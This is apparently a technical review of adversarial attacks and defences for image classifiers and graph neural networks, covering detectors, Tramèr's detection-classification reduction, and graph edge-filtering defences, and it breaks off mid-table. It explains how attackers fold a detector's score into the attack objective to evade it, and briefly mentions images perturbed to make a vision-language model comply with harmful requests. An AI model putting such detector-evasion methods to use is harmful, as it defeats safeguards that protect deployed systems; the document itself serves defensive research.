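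Perturbations that exploit non-robust features should also transfer between models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, because those features predict the class in new data too. Perturbations that exploit chance patterns, such as the spurious tokens that Kuleshov and colleagues describe in text, should transfer mainly between models trained on the same sample. Varying only the training sample would help to separate these two sources of transfer.

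If non-robust features are the main problem, a defender has to stop the model from using them, and training it to be more accurate on the same data won't do that. Adversarial training does, but it reduced accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.25% to 90.83% in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Combining several ordinary models would offer little protection, because they would probably learn the same non-robust features.

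If superposition matters most, defenders should compress features less, which requires a larger network or one that represents fewer features. Gorton and Lewis regard this as a basic trade-off, because superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one. Stevinson and colleagues warn that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, may increase vulnerability by concentrating the representation in fewer dimensions. In their experiment, stronger weight decay made attacks follow the predicted interference more closely, but this doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

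Preventing transfer would protect a model only from attackers who have to work from a substitute. Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST variant suggests that transfer may be preventable even when a model is vulnerable to direct attack. An attacker with full access doesn't need the shared patterns. Nakkiran's perturbations avoided them and still fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. A defence that only looks for these patterns will therefore miss attacks designed for one model.

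## Can a detector built on shared properties recognise attacks it has not seen?

A detector only has to flag a suspicious input, which seems easier than classifying it correctly. Some detectors train on examples of known attacks and rely on new attacks leaving similar traces. Others learn only what normal inputs look like and flag anything unusual. Both kinds have scored well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but their scores often fall against attacks that were.

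### From a property to an alarm

A detector turns a property into a number, called a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the property is fine detail, the score could be the share of a picture's energy in high frequencies. The word-frequency detector for text replaced the rare words and used the resulting drop in the model's confidence as its score.

The true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so one pair of rates describes a detector at only one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a random attacked input scores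 higher than a random normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

How useful an alarm is also depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Only about 0.2% of its alarms are real, or one in 527.

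A test with equal numbers of normal and attacked inputs hides this problem, because the same detection and false-alarm rates would then make 95% of the alarms real. When attacks are this rare, the detector could flag only about one normal input in 10,500 if half of its alarms are to be real. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the detector can do this, because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

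### Measuring how a neighbourhood fills up

An early and influential score came from the idea that adversarial inputs leave the data manifold. In 2018, Ma, Li and colleagues proposed in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that a perturbation raises the number of dimensions the data seem to have around an input. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in $D$ dimensions by $2^D$. One can therefore estimate the dimension from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

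$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

The estimate is 1.7 if the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 if they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. An input that lies away from the data gets a high estimate because its neighbours are all at roughly equal distances from it.

The score depends only on these distances, so an attacker can lower it by moving the input further into the wrong class, until the distances are typical of a normal member of that class. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) counts this method among the detectors that adaptive attackers easily break, citing a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

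### Training on some attacks and testing on others

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector trained on one attack recognises another. Their detector computes 51 numbers from the picture, without using the attacked network's internals, and passes them to a small classifier. Nine describe frequencies, such as the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands and how evenly the energy is distributed. Another 39 describe brightness gradients, including a 36-bin histogram of the directions in which brightness changes. The remaining three measure the density of edges, the texture, and how far the picture lies from a reference set of normal pictures.

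They tested the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial pictures based on ImageNet. Half of the pictures in each test were normal. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. The table shows some results for attacks absent from training. XGBoost combines many small decision trees.

| Classifier | Attack in training | Attack in testing | Accuracy | AUC |
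|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 99.35% | 0.999 |
| XGBoost | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | 91.60% | 0.998 |
| XGBoost | PGD | DAmageNet | 91.88% | 0.997 |
| XGBoost | Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 89.84% | 0.993 |
| Support vector machine | Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 88.79% | 0.980 |
| Small neural network | Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 86.17% | 0.992 |

Accuracy fell by up to 13 percentage points while the AUC hardly changed. The scores still separated attacked pictures from normal ones, but the threshold that suited the training attack was wrong for the new one. XGBoost trained on Carlini-Wagner pictures was 99.7% accurate on that attack, so it flagged at most 0.6% of the normal pictures. If the normal pictures in the DAmageNet test were similar, nearly all the errors there came from missing about one in five attacked pictures. A defender could catch many of these by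 setting the threshold from normal pictures alone, for example at a false-positive rate of 1%.

XGBoost relied most on the share of energy in the middle frequencies, the evenness of the spectrum and one of the 36 direction bins. Yang and colleagues had chosen the frequency features because they expected perturbations to add high frequencies. The importance of the middle band fits better with Maiya and colleagues' finding that attacks on ImageNet networks concentrate at low to middle frequencies. It is not obvious why attacks in general would favour one direction, so the importance of the direction bin may reflect the particular attacks or how the pictures were prepared.

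Detection also became easier as perturbations grew. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 86.8% when each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255 and 98.2% with no limit. Even the smallest limit tested was twice the commonly used 8/255.

They also offer a proof that attacked and normal pictures are linearly separable in the space of the 51 features, but it shows only that one picture can be separated from its own perturbed version. The boundary lies halfway between the two, and such a boundary exists for any two different points. It depends on both pictures, whereas a detector receives only one and must use the same boundary for every input.

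None of the attacks in these tests tried to keep the 51 features normal. If a perturbation is small enough that the features change linearly with it, keeping all 51 fixed rules out only 51 of the 150,528 independent directions in an ImageNet photograph. Larger perturbations would need further corrections, because any added pattern changes the energy in its frequency band once it is large enough. Even so, a detector with so few measurements leaves an attacker who knows the features many perturbations to choose from.

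### If attacks can be told apart

Some of the accuracy a detector loses on unseen attacks must come from its reliance on traces specific to one method. Attack attribution, also known as the reverse engineering of deceptions, uses such traces to work out which method produced an adversarial example. This could help an investigator link incidents to the same attacker or choose a response suited to the method.

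Successful attribution would identify features that a general detector shouldn't rely on. Suppose a feature reliably distinguishes PGD pictures from Carlini-Wagner pictures made within the same budget. At least one of the two attacks then succeeds without that feature, so the feature is not necessary for an attack to succeed. A detector that relies on it will do well on the attack it trained on and worse on the other. Attribution wouldn't rule out a common property, though, because the two attacks may still share other features.

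Yang and colleagues' results suggest that both shared and attack-specific traces are present. XGBoost lost about eight percentage points of accuracy when it moved from PGD to Carlini-Wagner pictures, but the support vector machine reached 98.0% after the same change. The shared traces were therefore strong enough to detect the new attack, and XGBoost had probably overfitted to PGD. To separate the two kinds of trace, one could train a classifier to identify the attack, remove the features it uses, and check how well a detector works with the rest.

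### Learning only what is normal

A detector that learns from normal inputs alone doesn't depend on which attacks its designers collected. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* tests one on graph foundation models, which convert graphs from many fields into a shared representation before they make predictions. The detector computes the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the representations of unaltered inputs. It then scores a new representation $z$ by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

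$$s(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu),$$

which gives more weight to departures in directions where normal inputs vary little. The study ran this density test on three models. It measured the effective number of dimensions with the formula that Salvatore and colleagues used for a network's idea of a class.

| Model | Effective dimensions | AUC, ordinary attack | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | AUC, adaptive attack |
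|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 5 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.74 |
| GFT | 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.88 |
| ZeroG | 73 | 0.66 | 8% | 0.92 |

Against the ordinary attack, the test was perfect in three to five dimensions and almost useless in 73. ZeroG represents nodes by embeddings of their text, which vary about equally in many directions. If normal representations follow a Gaussian distribution in $D$ dimensions, their squared distances average $D$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. An attack that adds 20 to the squared distance would then add more than six standard deviations in five dimensions, but only 1.7 in 73, which is within the usual variation. In the same study, AUCs were at most 0.72 and 0.67 for two further models, whose representations have 1,024 and 512 dimensions.

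The adaptive attacker added a penalty for leaving the region where normal representations lie. This penalty can push representations suspiciously close to the average, so for this comparison the detector also flagged inputs that were too typical, which is why the AUC for ZeroG rose to 0.92. This result is not evidence that the test protects ZeroG, because a sensible attacker would use the ordinary attack, which was harder to detect.

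For GraphAny, the attacker could push the AUC below 0.74, but only with an attack weaker than the ordinary one. The ordinary attack removed 37% of the model's correct predictions, and the detector caught it every time. With a light penalty, the AUC fell to 0.54, close to guessing, but the attack removed only 12% of correct predictions. Heavier penalties weakened the attack further and pushed the AUC back up to about 0.75.

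The result for GFT is less reassuring than the study suggests. A light penalty reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.87 and raised the attack's success from 0.48 to 0.58, so the ordinary attack was evidently not the strongest available. A detector with an AUC of 0.87 would also catch only about 48% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, assuming the scores of normal and attacked inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

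Another attack on GFT moved inputs towards the region typical of a wrong class, rather than just across the nearest decision boundary. Its success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary attack. It also evaded class-based detectors, which compare an input with its predicted class, and two tests designed for GFT had AUCs of only 0.60 and 0.54. The general density test still had an AUC of 0.85. On GraphAny, the same approach evaded the class-based detector but hardly ever changed a prediction.

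The attacks on GFT altered its internal representation directly, which an attacker who controls only the input graph can't do. Editing the graph may not allow such precise control, so real attacks could be weaker or easier to notice. Still, the experiments show that detection can work well when the model's representation has few dimensions, and that the number of dimensions matters more than the kind of data.

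### What does the proof about prime numbers guarantee?

Experiments can only cover attacks someone has tried. Kaul and colleagues aim to prove that attacks on images must be detectable. Their detector compares an image's embedding, the list of numbers a network computes before it chooses a class, with the image itself after every pixel value has been rounded to a prime number.

To round a value between 0 and 1, the detector multiplies it by $10^k$ and drops the fraction. It then moves to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel, and divides by $10^k$. With $k=2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The idea is that rounding removes much of a small perturbation while the embedding still moves towards the wrong class, so the picture's neighbours in the two spaces should no longer match.

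Because the two spaces have different dimensions, the detector can't compare positions directly. It uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares only the distances within each set of neighbours:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,i'}\sum_{j,j'} \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}\,\big(d_X(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_Y(y_j,y_{j'})\big)^2.$$

Here $\pi$ pairs the points $x_i$ in one space with the points $y_j$ in the other. The distance is zero if some pairing preserves all the distances within the sets. The detector computes three such measures of mismatch for the nearest neighbours and three for a fixed set of cluster centres, and gives all six to a support vector machine.

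The theorems set limits on this mismatch. For a normal picture with $K$ neighbours, the squared distance is at most $4(1-1/K)R^2$ with high probability, where $R$ is the sum of the bounds on the two neighbourhoods' radii. For an attacked picture it is at least

$$2\theta(1-\theta)\,(\gamma - D)^2$$

whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $D$. The neighbours in the embedding are divided into an inner and an outer group, with a share $\theta$ in the outer one. The gap between the groups is $\gamma$, and $D$ is the width of the neighbourhood among the rounded pictures. If the lower limit for attacked pictures exceeds the upper limit for normal ones, a threshold between them separates the two without error, apart from the small probability that a limit fails.

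The theorems don't show that this condition holds for every successful attack. The factor $2\theta(1-\theta)$ is at most 0.5, so with many neighbours, $\gamma - D$ must be about 2.8 times $R$. If the limits overlap, the final theorem may guarantee only that the difference in mismatch is at least zero, which is always true.

Kaul and colleagues also state that the guaranteed difference grows with the square of the perturbation's size $\epsilon$. They derive this under an assumption about how far the embedding $f(x)$ moves:

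$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2 \le d\,\sigma^2\epsilon^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the perturbation, $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\sigma$ is a constant. This limits the movement from above, but a guarantee of detection needs the embedding to move by at least some amount. If the inequality holds for one value of $\sigma$, it also holds for every larger value, so a guaranteed difference that grows with $\sigma^2$ can't follow from this assumption alone. In the explicit version of the lower limit, a larger perturbation actually makes the guarantee weaker. Some of the bounds also assume that the perturbation leaves the same nearest neighbours in place, although a successful attack should move the embedding towards those of another class.

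The theory covers only the nearest neighbours, and Kaul and colleagues describe its guarantees as local, but much of the practical success comes from the measures from the cluster centres. A detector that used only the nearest-neighbour measures was between 62.5% and 76.2% accurate on four attacks against a CIFAR-10 network. Adding the cluster-centre measures raised this to between 97.0% and 98.0%.

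With all six measures, accuracy exceeded 95% on 12 of 13 attacks and was 85.7% on blurred pictures. When attackers knew the method but not the secret bits, and tried to reduce the mismatch, detection was between 84% and 90% on three datasets. It is unclear how much the secret bits contribute. At $k=4$, a resolution that Kaul and colleagues use in their examples, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding moves a value by less than 0.0036, under one brightness step. The rounded picture is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker could probably predict most of its neighbours without knowing the bits.

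### Putting the detector into the attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and showed that tests against fixed attacks can be misleading. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not, which makes them incidental in this report's terms.

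An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the attack's objective, for example by minimising

$$L(f, x+\delta, y_{\text{targ}}) + c\,\max\big(0,\ s(x+\delta) - t\big),$$

where $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the class the attacker wants, $s$ is the detector's score, $t$ is its threshold and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the classifier choose the wrong class, and the second is zero once the detector raises no alarm. If an attack on the classifier can follow gradients, so can this one, provided the score changes smoothly with the input. Detectors that involve rounding or random choices are harder to attack in this way, because the attacker has to approximate those steps.

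### A good detector implies a good classifier

The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that others will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a classifier can reject an input instead of naming a class. It is robust for a picture $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn such a robust classifier into one that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

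The new classifier first runs the detector on an altered picture $\hat{x}$ and keeps the answer if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's class.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different picture $x'$, the classification is still correct. By the triangle inequality, $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, and the detector correctly classifies everything it accepts within that distance. The argument works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

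The search would take far too long for a deep network, so this isn't a practical way to build a classifier. Someone could also accept that a slow robust classifier exists and still hope to build a fast detector. Tramèr replies that the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and that lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than lack of computing power does. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether a classifier could be far more robust if it were allowed to run slowly at test time.

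The result can be used to check published claims. Tramèr compared the accuracy claimed for each of 14 detectors at distance $\epsilon$ with that of the best robust classifiers at $\epsilon/2$. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One detector's claimed accuracy was 75% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best had 30%. For the detector he lists as Ma and colleagues (2018), apparently the one based on local intrinsic dimensionality, the claimed accuracy was at least 99% on MNIST at length 4.2, while the best classifier had 72% at half that length.

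Most of these claims came from tests against fixed attacks, so they don't show how the detector would handle the worst case within the budget. Even adaptive tests can be too weak. One MNIST detector reported good results against adaptive attacks of length up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace many of the digits with real ones from another class, which a detector would have no basis for flagging.

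Tramèr notes that the result also applies to detectors that use secret random bits. If Kaul and colleagues' PGD attack used the common limit of 8/255, and their network misclassified about 5% of normal images, their detector's 97.8% accuracy would imply a classifier with about 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy achieved at 4/255 without extra training data at about 79%. The 97.8% is therefore better read as a result against that particular PGD attack than as an estimate of worst-case accuracy.

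A converse theorem shows that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it is classified differently. The option to reject can therefore double the distance a defence covers. Provably robust methods follow this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately built detector has 37% at 8/255.

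## Does removing suspicious changes protect the model?

Many defences remove whatever looks suspicious in an input and classify what remains, whereas a detector flags the input and leaves someone to decide what to do with it. Graph defences are the clearest example, since many start from a stated observation about attacks and delete or weaken the edges that fit it. Defences that remove suspicious changes can tolerate more false alarms than a detector can, because deleting a few harmless edges from a large graph may reduce accuracy only slightly.

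### Four graph defences and the observations behind them

Attacks tend to link nodes with different features, so Jaccard-GCN deletes links between dissimilar nodes and trains an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) on the remaining graph. In a citation network, a paper's features usually record which words it contains. For each link, the defence computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It deletes the link if the similarity is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it deletes only links between papers with no words in common. If two papers have 20 words each and share one, their similarity is 1/39, or 0.026, so their link would stay.

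SVD-GCN is the defence that Entezari and colleagues built on their observation that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. It keeps only the $r$ largest ones,

$$A \approx A_r = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th largest singular value and $u_k v_k^\top$ is the pattern that belongs to it. The GCN then works with $A_r$ instead of the original graph.

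ProGNN assumes that natural graphs are sparse, low-rank and smooth (linked nodes have similar features), and that attacks disturb these properties. It learns a new matrix of edge weights $S$ together with the network, by minimising

$$L + \beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \beta_3\|S\|_* + \beta_4\|S\|_1.$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$, and $d_i$ is the total weight of its edges. The second term keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received, and the third penalises edge weight between dissimilar nodes. The last two terms are the sum of the singular values of $S$, which favours low rank, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours few edges. The constants $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ set the balance between the terms.

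GNNGuard uses the same observation as Jaccard-GCN but applies it inside the network. Before each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the representations of linked nodes. It drops links with a similarity below 0.1 and weights the rest according to their similarity. In later layers, the representations already include information from neighbours, so comparing them may pick up differences that the raw word lists don't show.

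A false link does harm mostly through the class towards which the new neighbour pushes the network's prediction. None of these defences can look up classes, because predicting them is the task. They rely on shared words or singular values instead, so an attacker only has to find changes that pass these checks and still mislead the network.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorts 49 published defences into categories and tests seven. The researchers chose these before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence in each category. Besides the four above, they tested three that don't filter edges directly. GRAND trains on copies of the graph with randomly blanked features. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain values. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over a node's neighbours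 with something closer to a median, which a few extreme neighbours affect less.

Almost all earlier evaluations had used perturbations made for an undefended GCN and relied on them transferring to the defended model. The study compared such perturbations with attacks designed for each defence, with full knowledge of the model and the data. It covered attacks before and after training, on single nodes and on the whole test set. For attacks on the test set, it plotted the defended network's accuracy against the attack budget and measured robustness as the area between that line and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Beyond the budget at which the two lines meet, ignoring the edges gives better accuracy than using the defence.

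Attacks designed for each defence lowered its measured robustness by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of comparisons. Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers reported.

SVD-GCN did worst. On the citation network Cora ML, an attacker could push its accuracy below 24% by changing 2% of the edges (about 100). In one setting its accuracy fell to 9%, lower than random guessing would score on seven equally common classes.

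These comparisons probably overstate how well the defences work. The researchers adjusted each defence's settings to make it as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the unaltered graph. They also note that others have spent years refining attacks on the GCN, so its measured robustness is probably close to its true robustness, whereas someone may still find a better attack on one of the defences. The main experiments used two graphs of about 2,000 nodes each, but a smaller test on a network of 169,000 papers gave a similar result. A filter based on feature similarity helped somewhat against an attacker who didn't know about it, but against one who did, it left the network slightly less robust than an undefended GCN.

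### The typical property depends on the defence

An appendix to the study describes its strongest attacks on each model. It gives averages over the node pairs that the attacks linked or unlinked, and the table compares these with the averages for attacks on an undefended GCN.

| Defence | What it removes or weakens | Pairs of nodes changed by the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Links between nodes with too few shared features | Have some features in common, but share a class no more often |
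| SVD-GCN | Changes to the small singular values | Have very many links, lie near the centre of the graph and share a class more often |
| GNNGuard | Links between nodes with dissimilar representations | Have very similar features and share a class more often |
| Soft-Median-GDC | The influence of neighbours far from the median | Share a class more often, and have more similar features when the attack targets one node |
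| GRAND | No particular kind of link | Have features at least as dissimilar |

Attacks on the undefended GCN link dissimilar nodes, while attacks on GNNGuard link similar ones. Someone who studied attacks on only one of these models could therefore mistake a pattern in those attacks for a property that all successful attacks need.

Attacks on Jaccard-GCN had to choose pairs of nodes that shared some features, but these pairs belonged to different classes as often as in attacks on the undefended network. Shared features are therefore a loose stand-in for a shared class, and requiring them ruled out some links without ruling out the harmful kind, which join different classes. GNNGuard, SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC seem to have done better, because attackers had to settle for more pairs of the same class. This evidently weakened the attacks, but not enough to make most of these defences clearly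 better than no defence.

Some of these figures are harder to interpret because the averages combine added and deleted links. Deleting a link between two similar papers of the same class reduces homophily, but it raises the average similarity and the share of pairs with a common class. Attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC deleted the most links, so deletions may explain part of the shift in their rows. They can't explain all of it, since the attacks on every model mostly added links.

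SVD-GCN's weakness comes from what its low-rank approximation keeps. If one entry in a node's row of the adjacency matrix changes while the leading patterns stay the same, the share of the change that survives depends on how strongly those patterns involve the nodes concerned. Averaged over all nodes, this share is the rank $r$ divided by the number of nodes, which is only 2% for a rank of 50 and the 2,485 nodes of Cora ML. Ordinary attacks fail because the approximation erases nearly everything they change. But the leading patterns tend to have a few large entries, which probably belong to the best-connected nodes, and most of a change to these nodes can survive. The defence therefore protects most of the matrix by making the network depend more heavily on a small part of it.

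The attacks on SVD-GCN also disturbed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on the undefended GCN did. Even against the undefended GCN, some effective attacks mainly changed the large values. Successful attacks therefore don't need to confine their changes to the small singular values, so the spectral pattern is incidental. Entezari and colleagues' own test, LowBlow, had not settled this.

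The study argues that such changes would not necessarily be easier to notice, because a defender who has never seen the unaltered graph has nothing to compare the spectrum with. It also cites earlier work in which forcing an attack to preserve the degree distribution hardly affected its success.

The preference for adding links is the only trait in the appendix that held for every model. It is of little use to a defender, because the graph doesn't record which of its links are new.

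### Attackers who don't know the defence

Filtering edges can still help against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran over 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. They targeted nodes that the network had classified correctly, and deliberately included well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack and which earlier tests tended to omit.

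Six published attacks, each allowed to change one edge per target after training, fooled a GCN on 26% to 32% of the targets in Cora but fooled GNNGuard on only 7% to 8%. On Citeseer, the figures were 23% to 35% for the GCN and 3% to 5% for GNNGuard. Ngo and colleagues also built a deliberately simple attack that picks nodes by their degree and features, without gradients. On Cora, it fooled the GCN only half as often as the published attacks did, but it fooled GNNGuard almost as often, at 6%. The published attacks therefore gained very little from their optimisation once GNNGuard had filtered the edges.

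This is compatible with GNNGuard's poor showing against informed attackers, because Ngo and colleagues assume in their benchmark that neither side knows the other's method, and they exclude attacks built to get round a particular defence. They did optimise one attack directly against the defended models, and it performed about the same as the uninformed version. That is weak evidence of robustness, because a gradient-based attack gets no information about the links that a hard threshold discards. Optimising a standard attack against a defence may therefore not make the attack much stronger.

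### Learning what an attack looks like

The obvious response to these failures is to learn what distinguishes adversarial edges instead of choosing properties by hand. In *GPROMPTSHIELD*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most defences fail against informed attackers because they rely on specific properties, such as increased heterophily, that an attacker can avoid causing. They prefer a detection method from earlier work that learns the difference. Its designers generate attacks during training, treat the resulting edges as out-of-distribution examples, and train several detectors to separate them from the original edges.

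But a learned property can be just as incidental as a chosen one, because the detector is trained only on the edges its training attacks produced. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for edges it accepts, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors.

Song and colleagues also continue to use hand-picked properties. Their method adapts a pretrained graph network to a new task by adding learned vectors, called prompts, to the nodes' features without changing the network itself. One prompt goes to nodes with few links, another to nodes that differ from their neighbours, and a third to nodes at the ends of edges that the detector flags. They removed each prompt in turn and tested the method on two graphs, with two sizes of training set and two attacks. Averaged over these eight cases, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points without the prompt for nodes that differ from their neighbours,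 1.1 without the detector's prompt, and 0.5 without the prompt for nodes with few links. The old observation about dissimilar neighbours thus contributed about twice as much as the learned detector, at least against attackers who ignored the defence.

Their theoretical argument doesn't help much either. It shows that a set of prompts exists which would restore the network's original output, under a linear model of the network. The solution is

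$$M = -(BN)^{-1}\,\Delta A\,X,$$

where $M$ contains the prompts, $B$ depends on the attacked graph, $N$ records which node gets which prompt, $X$ holds the features and $\Delta A$ is the attacker's change. A defender who knew $\Delta A$ could undo the attack directly and would need no prompts. The matrix $BN$ also has one row per node and one column per type of prompt, so it can have an inverse only if there are as many types as nodes. The method uses three or four types on graphs with more than 2,000 nodes.

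For their adaptive test, Song and colleagues used graphs from the collection that accompanies *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. These graphs were designed to attack four other defences (SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN) without any knowledge of the prompts, so this is a transfer test. The paper recommends such a test as a minimum requirement but warns that it does not replace an attack designed for the defence being tested. In the paper's experiments, the attack designed for a given model was the most effective one in 15 of 16 cases. The paper adds that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs aimed at it.

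With five labelled nodes per class and the better of two pretrained networks, the prompts for suspicious nodes gave 46% to 57% accuracy on these graphs. A second strategy gave 63% to 66%. It trains a simple classifier on the node features alone, then tunes the prompts using that classifier's most confident predictions as extra labels. It doesn't try to recognise false edges. It works because the attacks changed only edges and left the features reliable, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who could change both.

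Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, derive a property from learning theory instead. They define a quantity called graph kernel complexity,

$$\mathrm{GKC}(H) = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N},$$

where $H$ measures how similar each pair of nodes is after one round of mixing with neighbours, $y$ contains provisional labels from a clustering algorithm, and $N$ is the number of nodes. They prove that a lower value gives a lower upper bound on the error of a simple two-layer network. Each edge then gets a score equal to the absolute change in this complexity when one removes the edge, and the defence deletes the edges with the highest scores.

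Because the score is an absolute value, an edge whose removal would lower the complexity gets the same score as one whose removal would raise it by the same amount, although only the first is a good candidate for deletion. Jia and colleagues' bound for the graph after deletion doesn't resolve this, since it becomes looser as the deleted edge's score increases. High scores may well pick out false edges in practice, as their experiments suggest, but the theory doesn't explain why. The five attacks they list all alter the graph before the defence is applied. But an attacker can compute the scores as easily as the defender can, because they depend only on the graph and the features.

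Even a detector that resists informed attackers may not be accurate enough to clean a graph. *EDoG* (2022) combines a generative model of the graph with a search for outliers, and reports that a strong adaptive attack had difficulty evading it. Its AUC reaches 0.8 when the defender doesn't know the type of attack. If the scores of real and false edges follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches about 32% of the false edges when it also flags 5% of the real ones. If an attacker added 253 false edges to Cora ML, equal to 5% of its real edges, removing every flagged edge would delete about 82 false edges and 253 real ones.

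### Adding clean data instead of removing edges

A defender can also keep the suspicious edges and try to outweigh them with new data. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on the attacked graph to produce new labelled nodes and edges connecting them to the existing ones. The generator compresses each node and its neighbourhood into a short code, then produces new codes with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. To avoid copying the attack, the generator learns to ignore unreliable edges and favours codes of low rank. The preference for low rank is based on another observation about attacks, that the leading directions of these codes hold more information about the classes than about the perturbation.

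Wang and colleagues tested the method with SG-GSR, an existing robust network, against Metattack, which changed 25% of the edges. The method raised SG-GSR's accuracy on Cora from 77.8% to 79.1%. An earlier generator without these precautions had lowered it to 75.6%, presumably because it reproduced some of the damage. An ordinary GCN gained far more, rising from 47.5% to 61.4%, but remained well below SG-GSR.

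Part of the gain is unrelated to the attack, because the new nodes also improved SG-GSR on unaltered graphs, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. On Pubmed, this improvement was larger than the one under attack. Extra labelled examples help most classifiers. Enlarging the graph also reduces the proportion of false edges. On Citeseer, adding 785 edges lowered it from 25% to 20.6% without removing any false ones.

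In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the generator, the edge selection, the low-rank penalty and the final network. The attacker changes the enlarged graph, including edges to the new nodes, and may change as many edges as in the ordinary attack. In a second version, the attacker also accounts for the edge selection when computing gradients.

| Graph | Ordinary attack: SG-GSR alone / with new nodes | Informed attack: alone / with new nodes | Informed attack including edge selection: alone / with new nodes |
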